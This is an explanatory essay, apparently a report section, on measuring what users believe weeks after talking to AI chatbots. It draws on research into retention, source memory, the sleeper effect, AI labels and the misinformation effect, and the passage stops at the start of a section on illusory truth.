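# Measuring what users believe weeks after AI conversations

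## Why an accurate answer does not settle what the user will believe

A delayed belief test evaluates an AI system by its effect on what users believe. Researchers let participants talk to a chatbot, wait days, weeks or months, and then ask what they believe about the subject of the conversation, without letting them consult the chatbot. Most AI evaluations involve no users. An evaluator asks the system a set of questions and reports the share it answers correctly. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the evaluation methods behind current AI rules largely compare systems with each other and often do not adequately measure the systems' effects on users.

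This section distinguishes three quantities. Output accuracy is the share of an AI system's statements or answers that are correct. Immediate belief is what a person believes when asked right after the conversation. Retained belief is what the person believes when asked days, weeks or months after the conversation, without access to the AI system.

### From an answer to a later belief

A hypothetical user, Ines, has left cooked rice on the kitchen counter overnight and asks a chatbot whether reheating it will make it safe. The chatbot correctly replies that reheating kills many of the bacteria but does not make the rice safe, because some bacteria produce a toxin that survives the heat. It also says, wrongly, that rice keeps for ten days in the fridge, when food-safety agencies advise a much shorter time. Three weeks later, a researcher asks Ines what she believes. She vaguely remembers that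 reheating kills the bacteria, and says that rice left out overnight is fine if you heat it through. She also says that rice keeps for two days in the fridge, as she has always thought, because she only skimmed the sentence about ten days and doesn't remember it.

So Ines ended up with a false belief from the correct statement but not from the wrong one. An evaluator with an answer key would have passed only the correct statement, even though it was the one that misled her.

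Several steps lay between the chatbot's knowledge and Ines's later belief, and each could have gone differently. She had to ask a question that contained the relevant facts. If she had asked only whether heat kills bacteria in rice, a plain yes would have been defensible but no use to her. The chatbot had to answer the question as she put it. She had to notice the part that mattered, understand it and accept it. She then had to store it in memory, where people tend to keep the gist of what they read and lose the qualifications. Weeks later she had to recall it, and by then she might also have forgotten whether it came from a chatbot, a packet or a friend. Measuring output accuracy tests only the chatbot's answer. Questioning Ines right after the chat would also test whether she had noticed, understood and accepted the part that mattered, but only a later question can test what she still remembers.

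### The argument for measuring later

The case for delayed measurement rests on three premises:

1. People act on their beliefs at times when the AI system is absent.
2. Output accuracy does not fix immediate belief.
3. Immediate belief does not fix retained belief.

If all three premises hold, anyone who wants to know which beliefs people will act on after using an AI system has to measure those beliefs after a delay. Accurate answers and true beliefs can still be related, and they surely are. The premises require only that one quantity does not fix the other, meaning that knowing one is not enough to work out the other. Experiments are needed to find out how tight the links are. If they turned out to be very tight, output accuracy would be a good stand-in for delayed tests, which would then waste money.

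The premise that people act without consulting the AI is the least controversial, at least for now. Ines cooks dinner without asking it, and people vote, argue with relatives and decide whether to see a doctor about a pain based largely on what they already think. The premise holds less well for someone who checks everything with an assistant first.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, makes the closest existing argument, about AI tools that help people check facts. He separates three things that evaluators tend to conflate: how well the tool performs, whether it corrects a user's belief about the claim being checked, and what the user can do later without it. Because he is interested in skill, he requires the later test to use claims the person has never seen; otherwise, he warns, researchers may just be measuring memory for an earlier claim or correction.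 A study of retained belief needs to measure that memory, because a person can remember every fact from a conversation without getting better at judging new claims, or can get better at it and forget the facts.

### Random assignment and effect sizes

Suppose researchers surveyed people who had asked a chatbot about rice and people who had not. A difference in their beliefs might come from the chatbot, but it might equally come from whatever led some of them to ask, since people who ask may worry more about food or know less about it. A randomised experiment removes this ambiguity. A computer randomly assigns some participants to talk to the chatbot (the treatment group) and others to do something else (the comparison group), such as have an unrelated chat, search the web or read a textbook passage. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought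 to record. If their average beliefs later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assigned activity caused the difference.

Researchers often report such differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. If scores on a test average 50 with an SD of 10 and follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. A treatment that raises the average to 55 has an effect of 0.5 SD, and the average treated person scores higher than about 69% of the comparison group. On a test with an SD of 20, the same five points would be 0.25 SD. Using SD lets researchers compare studies that used different tests, but it doesn't show how important an effect is. An improvement of 0.25 SD in knowing when to call an ambulance may matter more than an improvement of 1 SD in knowing animal trivia.

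### Accurate models, mistaken users

The strongest evidence that an accurate system can leave its users mistaken comes from medical self-assessment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK were given written scenarios to treat as their own. In one, a student develops a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) or to join a comparison group. People in the comparison group used whatever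 they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at naming the course of action, and they did worse at naming conditions. The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of people using the models.

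The transcripts show where accuracy was lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information needed for a diagnosis, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full text. Users then left many of the correct conditions out of their final lists. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, while users' final lists held 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. A shorter list has fewer chances of containing a correct condition, which explains some of the loss. But the two percentages are close enough to suggest that users picked from the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance.

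The researchers could not have predicted this from the usual tests either. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions matched to the scenarios, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

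The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were playing a role and felt no pain or fear. They used models from 2024, and developers have since worked on the step where users left out information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who missed a diagnosis of gallstones after not mentioning where the pain was or how severe or frequent it was. It also reports OpenAI's figure that current ChatGPT models ask a follow-up question about six times as often as the earlier version. That should help, and would bring chatbots closer to medical practice, where diagnosis relies heavily on taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. The same paper summarises a 2026 evaluation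 of ChatGPT Health in which what the user passed on still mattered a good deal. When family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The exact percentages in Bean and colleagues' study are probably out of date, but the gap they found has not clearly closed.

Outside medicine, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users accept an answer after reading it. The 304 participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought a statement was, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and moved the slider again. The responses varied in how detailed they were and how confident they sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also moved the slider, but persuaded fewer people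 to change sides. In a surprising number of trials, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Checking only whether an answer is correct would miss these misreadings.

### A ranking that reverses within a week

Both of those experiments measured only immediate belief. The classic demonstration of what happens later is *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In its first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then reread one passage for another seven minutes and, for the other, wrote down everything they could remember, without seeing the text or getting feedback. A final test five minutes, two days or a week later measured how many of each passage's 30 ideas they could recall. A second experiment, with 180 students, divided the learning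 session into four periods and varied how many were spent reading and how many self-testing.

| Learning session | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read, then reread | 81% | 42% |
| Experiment 1: read, then self-test | 75% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: four reading periods | 83% | 40% |
| Experiment 2: three reading periods, one self-test | 78% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: one reading period, three self-tests | 71% | 61% |

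After five minutes, students who reread a passage remembered more of it than students who tested themselves, by 0.52 SD. By the second day the self-testers were ahead, recalling 68% against 54%, and after a week they led by 14 percentage points (0.83 SD). In the second experiment, students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, while those who mostly tested themselves read it three or four times. The students who only read still remembered far less after a week, although they had been the most confident that they would remember it.

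Anyone who compared the two methods only with a test at the end of the session would have recommended the wrong one. The same could happen with two chatbots, one that gives a clear answer and one that makes the user work it out. The experiment does not show that it will, because recalling a passage is not the same as believing a claim, the material was uncontroversial, and a week is short compared with the months over which a belief about vaccines or pensions might matter. But it does refute the general assumption that whatever leaves people best informed now also leaves them best informed later. It also complicates delayed tests, because asking people questions straight after a conversation is itself a memory exercise that can change what they retain.

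### Can people not just ask again?

Forgetting seems a minor problem for someone with a phone. If Ines is unsure about rice, she can ask the chatbot again. On this view, she can sensibly rely on the chatbot for the facts and remember only where to find them.

*Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), a well-known paper, supports that picture with four experiments on how people remember when they can look things up. Students read trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who thought a computer had saved the statements for later recalled fewer of them than those who expected no further access. People who expected future access were also better at remembering where to find the information. In a separate experiment, students answered hard or easy quiz questions and then named the colour in which words appeared on a screen. Words such as "Google"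 slowed them down more after hard questions, as if they were already thinking about computers.

The replication record is mixed, and people often misreport it. The *Google Effects on Memory* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, and marks it "failed". That attempt covered only the colour-naming experiment. Sparrow objected that the replicators had repeated words and had set the accompanying memory task differently, and that the old list of computer terms was out of date. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a further attempt, in Germany, that took these objections into account. Its data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Neither attempt tested whether people remember saved information less well, which is the finding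 that matters here.

Scholars at a 2018 conference reported repeated failures to reproduce that finding, according to The Hechinger Report. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, then found a condition that may explain some of those failures. They reproduced the effect when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably, but found no sign of it when the practice round had shown that saving was unreliable. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports a similar result with a different task, in which people who relied on an external display worked faster but remembered less of what they had copied. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled results across studies and found that people who already know a lot are less susceptible. It is reasonable to conclude that people do commit less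 to memory when they trust the storage, and to set aside the colour-naming result.

So the objection describes something real, but it is weak because people look things up when they notice that they do not know. In the German study, 73% of those who answered said they would search the internet when faced with a hard general knowledge question, but a question only feels hard to someone who lacks an answer. Ines is sure that reheating is enough, so nothing prompts her to check. Her confidence is a poor guide to whether she needs to, as it was for Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders. The Hechinger Report describes a similar pattern in five experiments from 2021, in which people who searched for a page learned less from it than people who received the same text directly, and were at least as confident.

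When people consult an AI system before acting, a closed-book test understates how well they will do. Researchers can address this with the access rule, which sets what participants may consult during the later test. Trattner points out that tests with and without sources measure different capabilities.

### Can developers be responsible for memory?

A developer can correct a false sentence in a chatbot's output, but it cannot make users pay attention or keep them from forgetting, so it seems unfair to grade a company on what its customers remember.

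A randomised comparison answers this complaint because it measures how much users remember with one design relative to another, rather than in absolute terms, and developers control the design. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several chatbots built to slow users down in different ways. Two significantly improved users' recognition of the material compared with ordinary ChatGPT. One was called Elenchus, after the Greek term for Socratic questioning. The other, Less is More, gave one sentence at a time, so users tended to build up the full answer themselves over many turns. The paper links this to the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

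The other designs brought no significant gain, and the better memory from Less is More came with a much longer conversation. Many users would not want that when they only need a fact such as the boiling point of ethanol. The evidence shows that developers have some influence over what people remember, but it does not establish how much of that influence they should use.

### What about everything else that shapes a belief?

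Between a conversation and a test three weeks later, people read the news, talk to friends and use other chatbots. As a result, no one can trace an individual's later belief to one chat. For example, nobody can prove that Ines would have thought differently about rice if she had never asked.

The problem is much smaller for groups, because random assignment spreads these other influences evenly. Friends and newspapers also reach the comparison group, so their effects cancel out on average when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. Some later influences are consequences of the conversation, as when a participant reads further at home because the chatbot made them curious. These do not cancel out, nor should they, because they are part of the conversation's effect. Outside influences still add variation between people, which makes a small effect harder to detect and means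 the study needs more participants.

Two difficulties remain, because random assignment protects a comparison only as long as the groups stay separate and the participants come back. Trattner lists both among the conditions for a causal interpretation. Participants must not affect one another's results, and researchers must either observe enough of the outcomes or have a defensible way of handling the missing ones. AI makes it harder to keep the groups separate. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about randomised studies of AI use, who described systems that change mid-study and comparison groups with AI tools already built into their daily work. If half the comparison group ask their own chatbots the same question during the delay, the measured difference shrinks even though the original conversation had its full effect.

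### What output accuracy does better

Answer keys are still useful. When a delayed test shows that a chatbot's users hold a false belief about rice, an evaluator cannot tell from the result alone whether the chatbot said something false, said something true in a confusing way, or was never asked the relevant question. Checking the output can locate the faulty sentence so that a developer can fix it. An evaluator can also check thousands of answers in the time it takes to recruit the first participants for a follow-up study.

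Accuracy and retained belief should also be measured together because a developer who cared only about retained belief could do well by making a chatbot simple and insistent, dropping qualifications that users would forget anyway. Its users might score well on a later test even though some of what they were told was not quite true. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) treats accuracy as something a trustworthy system must have before other questions arise, but argues that it is insufficient because an accurate system can still give users no adequate grounds to rely on an answer or to contest it. Someone who accepts a correct diagnosis only because the chatbot sounded sure holds a true belief for a bad reason, and neither an answer key nor a memory test would detect this.

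Bean and colleagues' study needed more than one measure. Judging by the users' scores alone, the three models would have appeared to have little medical knowledge. The researchers also scored the models without users and read the conversations, which showed that the models had the knowledge but it was being lost before it reached the user.

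## How people forget where a claim came from

Three weeks after her chat with an AI, Ines wrongly says that rice left out overnight is fine if you heat it through. If the researcher asks how she knows, she may also get the source wrong and say that she read it on the packet or that her mother told her. If she remembered that the claim came from the chat, she could allow for the chance that the chatbot was wrong or that she had misread its answer. But if she thinks her mother told her, she will probably trust the claim as much as she trusts her mother.

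Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is memory for the information itself, from source memory, which is memory for where, when or from whom it came. A person can have one without the other. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) discuss evidence that older adults have trouble remembering sources, and that ageing may damage source memory more than item memory. An older user might therefore do well on a test of what a chatbot told them but not remember that the information came from a chatbot.

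### Working out a source from the memory itself

The standard account is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out. On this account, memories carry no label that names their source. People infer the source, usually quickly and without noticing, from several kinds of evidence:

- perceptual detail, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a page
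- context, such as the place, the time and the mood they were in
- records of their own thinking, since a memory of struggling towards an idea suggests that the idea was theirs
- plausibility, as when someone half remembers a fact about drug doses and concludes that a pharmacist must have said it.

People tend to infer the wrong source for a memory when two sources leave similar traces. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives examples as minor as telling a joke to the person you heard it from and as serious as mistaking a dream of abuse for a real childhood event.

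Chatbot conversations probably leave weak evidence of where a claim came from. The window and typeface are the same whatever the subject, and a written answer has no face or voice. Users also do a good deal of thinking when they phrase the question, ask follow-ups and reword the answer for their own purposes. They may later take the memory of that effort as a sign that the content was theirs.

Remembering someone else's idea as one's own is called cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out sentences from an experimenter. They later misjudged the source of much of the material. People remember material better when they produce it themselves, which is called the generation effect, but producing it can harm their memory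 of its source when it resembles someone else's material. A chatbot that makes users build up the answer themselves might therefore help them remember a claim but make them more likely to forget where it came from.

### The sleeper effect

Losing track of a source can also change how strongly someone believes a claim. The sleeper effect is a rise over time in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. It is supposed to work like this:

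1. A person reads a message with convincing arguments, for example that a supplement improves sleep.
2. The person then meets a discounting cue, which is any reason to distrust the message. It might be the news that the manufacturer wrote it, or a note that its conclusion is false.
3. If a researcher asks straight away, the person has both in mind. The cue cancels out the arguments, and belief stays about where it was.
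4. Over the following weeks, the link between the arguments and the cue weakens. Thinking about sleep brings back the arguments but not the manufacturer.
5. If the researcher asks again, the person believes the claim more than before, despite having learned nothing new in its favour.

The term "sleeper effect" comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on opinions nine weeks after soldiers saw it than after five days. Hovland first suggested that people forget an untrustworthy source. But in later experiments participants could still name the source when asked, so he and Weiss proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the claim. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues suggested instead that a cue to distrust the message loses influence faster than the message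 itself. In their 17 experiments, published in 1988, the effect appeared mostly when the cue came after the message.

### How often does it happen?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether the sleeper effect is real. In 1973 Capon and Hulbert judged it so unreliable that other researchers should assume it did not exist. Others, including Cook and colleagues, answered that a fair test needs a message strong enough to persuade people and a cue strong enough to cancel that persuasion, and that many experiments had lacked one or the other.

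Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. Between the immediate and later tests, agreement with the message rose by an average of 0.08 SD both among people who had received a discounting cue (a reason to distrust the message) and among people who had never seen the message. On average, then, there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense. There was a weaker pattern, the relative sleeper effect, in which the advantage of a trusted source shrank over time. Messages from trusted sources lost 0.21 SD of their influence, while discounted messages lost none.

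The strict effect appeared under some conditions. Agreement rose by about 0.25 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, when the cue came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about the message because they had read it more than once, were personally affected by it or knew the subject. When the cue came first, agreement hardly changed. Agreement rose by 0.22 SD when the cue was a note saying the message was false, and by 0.02 SD when it was an untrustworthy source. The notes always came after the message, which may explain part of the difference. The length of the delay made no detectable difference. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest this is because people forget the arguments as fast as they forget the source.

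These results are less solid than you might expect from the number of data sets. The typical group had 27 people, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 SD reliably. Most of the favourable conditions varied between studies, so other differences between those studies could explain their apparent effects. The rise was largest where the cue had cancelled the message's effect most completely, which fits the theory. But this would happen to some extent anyway, because a group that scores low by chance on one test tends to score higher on the next. Only 11 data sets recorded how many people still remembered the cue. In those, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered it.

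*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments in which Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues showed Chinese participants true health headlines with or without an opening such as "Shocking!". The opening made people doubt the claim at first. Two weeks later, or 54 days later in an experiment with 503 people, the doubt had worn off. Kumkale and Albarracín had found no rise in belief when the cue came before the claim, as it did here. Belief also rose among participants whom the researchers reminded of the original opening, so forgetting the cue cannot be the whole explanation. People may have found the headlines more believable because they were seeing them for the second time. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, a reminder of the untrustworthy source did seem to prevent the rise, but the groups were so small that the difference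 could be due to chance.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested warnings like those on social media. The 418 people in the analysis rated 15 political and neutral headlines, three of them invented, and came back two weeks later. A warning that a headline was false appeared before the headline, directly under it or after participants had rated it, depending on their group. The warnings worked at first, but two weeks later, with no warnings on the screen, people again believed headlines they had known to be false, especially those that suited their politics. Warnings shown before the headline worked slightly better than the others. Every participant got some kind of warning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the warnings' effect was left after two weeks.

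*Debriefing works*, by contrast, suggests that a clear correction does not always wear off within a week. Participants read health stories and then learned that the stories were invented. A week later, they were no more inclined to act on the stories than people who had never seen them, and for a story about coffee they were slightly less inclined. However, the study measured intentions, which can stay the same while a belief shifts.

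### What to expect from "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbots often display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" near the box where users type. This line is a discounting cue, but users may well not notice it, or may notice it and believe the answer just as much. If it did make them doubt an answer at first, they might come to believe the answer once they had forgotten the line.

Many readers miss even a direct statement that an AI wrote something. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of people who read a text labelled as AI-generated said afterwards that it had no stated source, and only about 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Most readers had apparently never taken in the label, rather than forgetting it over weeks.

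Readers who notice a label often believe the text as much as they would without one. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and were about equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI, the label named a human policy expert, or there was no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. If a label does not lower belief at first, belief cannot rebound when readers later forget the label.

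The label mattered in at least one case. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that the researchers presented either as an AI or as a human. Confidence in the theory fell by 5.88 percentage points more when people thought they were talking to a human. If those who knew it was an AI later forgot this, their confidence in the theory might fall further, and the sleeper effect would make their beliefs more accurate.

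A permanent notice is also less likely to produce a sleeper effect because it is on the screen before the answer appears. In the pooled experiments, belief stayed flat when the cue came first. The notice is also worded generally, while readers who showed a sleeper effect had seen disclaimers that a particular message was false.

A standing notice should therefore usually have little effect at first, so there is little to fade over time. A sleeper effect is more likely when a chatbot argues for something at length and ends with a specific caveat, such as that the evidence for a treatment is weak, and the user reads closely because the treatment is for them. The meta-analysis suggests a rise of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in such cases.

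All of this extrapolates from essays, advertisements and headlines. No experiment appears to have shown people this kind of warning during a chatbot conversation and then measured their beliefs weeks later. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a conversation with a warning, the same conversation without one, or an unrelated activity, and measuring everyone's beliefs twice. A strict sleeper effect would be a rise in belief among the warned users but not in the unrelated-activity group.

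### Do people remember that it was an AI?

Users who remember that an answer came from an AI can discount it later even if they have forgotten the warning. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people register an AI source without prompting. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. After a short filler task, participants took a surprise test in which they picked the website each statement had come from.

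People's wrong answers show what they still remember about a source. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that it came from an AI, should guess another AI site such as Gemini rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this partial memory from lucky guesses. They estimated that participants had a 79% chance of recognising a statement. When participants had forgotten the exact website, their estimated chance of remembering whether it was AI or human-written was 12% for human-written sites and zero for AI sites.

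That is a striking result after a delay of minutes, but participants also remembered almost nothing about which website a statement had come from. Nothing in the task made sources important, so participants may have ignored them altogether. Someone who types a question into a chatbot knows they are using a chatbot, and may remember that source better.

### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues studied people who had used a chatbot themselves. The 184 participants listed five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then added a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again writing half themselves and taking half from the chatbot.

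About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea, and separately the sentence, had been their own or had come with AI support, and rated their confidence in each answer. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the second session would be about memory.

People recognised most of their work, from about 98% of items they had made alone down to 88% of those where the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence. They were much worse at saying whether they or the chatbot had come up with each idea and written each sentence.

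| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea's source | Odds compared with no AI | Correct about the sentence's source | Odds compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | – | 91.5% | – |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 95% lower | 79.0% | 65% lower |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 86% lower | 80.0% | 63% lower |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | about 70% lower | 89.2% | about 24% lower |

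With no AI involved, 92.4% of answers about the idea were right, or about 12.2 right answers for each wrong one. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, 37.7% were right, or about 0.6 for each wrong one. The odds of a right answer were therefore 95% lower (0.6 / 12.2 ≈ 0.05), which does not mean that people were right only 5% of the time. The share of right answers fell by about 55 percentage points. The two measures differed even more when the participant supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence. The odds were then 86% lower, but the share of right answers fell by only about 28 points, to 64%.

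The 37.7% accuracy is the most worrying figure, because random guessing would have been more accurate. People took credit for more than half of the ideas that they had got from the chatbot and then written up themselves. The source monitoring framework would predict this unconscious plagiarism, since writing about an idea leaves a memory of having thought about it.

The design of the test may have exaggerated the problem. Participants saw the sentence again but not the original idea, and 58.2% said that features such as tone, grammar or length could help them tell whether AI had been involved. Someone who judged the sentence's source by its style and assumed that the idea had the same source would be right when they or the chatbot had produced both, but wrong when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. Part of the advantage seen when both came from the same source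 may therefore reflect this assumption rather than better memory. Using a model similar to Metzger and colleagues', Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time, and otherwise guessed.

Participants were also overconfident. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end of the session, they overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so a person who scored 50% on ideas would typically have guessed 56%.

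The experiment tested whether people remembered who came up with an idea, not whether they believed factual claims. A proposal for reducing plastic waste is not true or false, and the researchers did not ask whether people found an idea more convincing once they thought it was their own. Participants could choose only between themselves and the AI, so the results do not show how often people confuse a chatbot with a newspaper or a friend. The researchers also did not test participants on the first day, so some of the confusion may have been there from the start rather than developing during the week.

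### Asking for the claim and its source separately

Researchers can detect source confusion in a delayed belief test by asking first about the claim and then about its source, with a confidence rating for each. In Ines's case, the researcher would first ask whether rice left out overnight is safe after reheating and how sure she is of her answer. The researcher would then ask where she learned this and how sure she is of the source.

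Researchers have to ask whether people believe the claim before asking where it came from. Mentioning the chatbot first could remind people of a reason for doubt that they would not have thought of on their own, which would hide the effect being tested. The source question works best in two steps, an open question followed by a list that includes the chatbot, a website, a friend, "I already believed this" and "I don't know". Kumkale and Albarracín point out that people who cannot recall a cue may still recognise it, so the two steps can show whether someone has forgotten the source completely or just needs a prompt.

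To interpret the answer, the researcher needs the transcript and a record of what Ines believed before the chat. Suppose she had no view about reheating then and now says, with 90% confidence, that it makes the rice safe. If she names her mother as the source and is 80% sure of it, she has confused her sources and is unlikely to notice. If she does not know where she heard the claim, she has forgotten the source but has not substituted a wrong one. If she names the chatbot, she still has a reason to check the claim. But if she already believed the claim before the chat, her mother may well be the real source.

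Some people will also guess that a claim came from the chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues' participants claimed to remember about a quarter of the items they had never seen. A delayed test should therefore include a few claims that never came up in the conversation, and the comparison group should answer the same questions. If 20% of users say they learned these extra claims from the chatbot, a similar share of their correct source answers may be guesses.

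## How false claims and corrections change in memory over weeks

Ines can also misremember a claim. In the three weeks after her chat, a friend might tell her something different about rice, she might see the same false claim again online, or she might forget a correction she had accepted. Each would change her belief in a different way and at a different speed, so the result of a delayed test depends partly on which day the researcher picks.

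### Misleading details after an event

The misinformation effect is an error in someone's memory of an event, caused by misleading information received afterwards. In the standard experiment, participants witness an event, receive misleading information about it and then take a memory test. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a road accident, for about three seconds each. In the slides, a red Datsun approaches a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign.

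The students then answered 20 questions about the accident. One question was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in another version, the yield sign. For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair. The right slide was chosen by 75% of students whose question had named the correct sign, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one. The misled students therefore did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

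Loftus and colleagues tested whether the misled students might have remembered the right sign but gone along with the questionnaire. They ran the experiment with another 90 students and afterwards asked them which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only two (12%) got both answers right.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested this again online, using a car accident filmed in the computer game Grand Theft Auto and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than the others. The effect was smaller when the test offered four options and participants bet points on their answers, so going along with the misleading statement probably explains only part of the effect.

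The misinformation effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and reports an average effect of about 0.74 SD. Warning people after they received the misinformation reduced the effect. But the results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

### Why a faded memory is easier to mislead

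In a larger experiment with the same slides, Loftus and colleagues tested 648 students either immediately or after 20 minutes, a day, two days or a week. Some students answered the questionnaire straight after the slides and others just before the test. Across the four delays, 46% of misled students chose the right sign if they had answered the questionnaire straight after the slides, compared with 31.5% if they had answered it just before the test.

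Someone who clearly remembers a stop sign can notice that a question about a yield sign is wrong. Two days later, they may have forgotten the stop sign. Students whose questionnaire mentioned no sign were only guessing by then. A person who has forgotten the sign can therefore come to remember the one suggested by the question, because they have no memory that contradicts it.

The students misled late also had the misleading sign fresher in their minds when they took the test, which could also explain the result. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that a better experiment would have varied the two intervals separately, but this would have needed nearly three times as many students. One pattern still favours the idea that weak memories are easier to mislead. Students who answered the questionnaire just before the test always had the misinformation fresh in their minds, but they chose the right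 sign less often the longer ago they had seen the accident.

People forget misinformation too. Students misled right after the slides scored far below chance on early tests but close to chance after a week, apparently because they had forgotten both the sign and the suggestion. The timing result may also apply only to small details. In a 1977 experiment about famous people, Dooling and Christiaansen found that misleading information distorted memory more when it came before the delay than after it. Nobody had a good explanation for why the two results differed.

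Psychologists still disagree about whether misinformation replaces the original memory or only blocks access to it. When the misleading option is left out of the test, misled participants can be as accurate as those who weren't misled, though slower, which suggests that some of the original memory survives. A delayed test can therefore show a large effect or none, depending on its answer options.

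These results suggest that chatbot users are most vulnerable to false details when they ask about something that happened a while ago. For example, a person who uses a chatbot to write up a doctor's appointment three weeks later is probably more likely to absorb a wrong detail than someone who does it the same evening.

### Repetition makes claims seem truer

Most questions to chatbots are about general facts, so the user has no memory of an event for the answer to distort. But people also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

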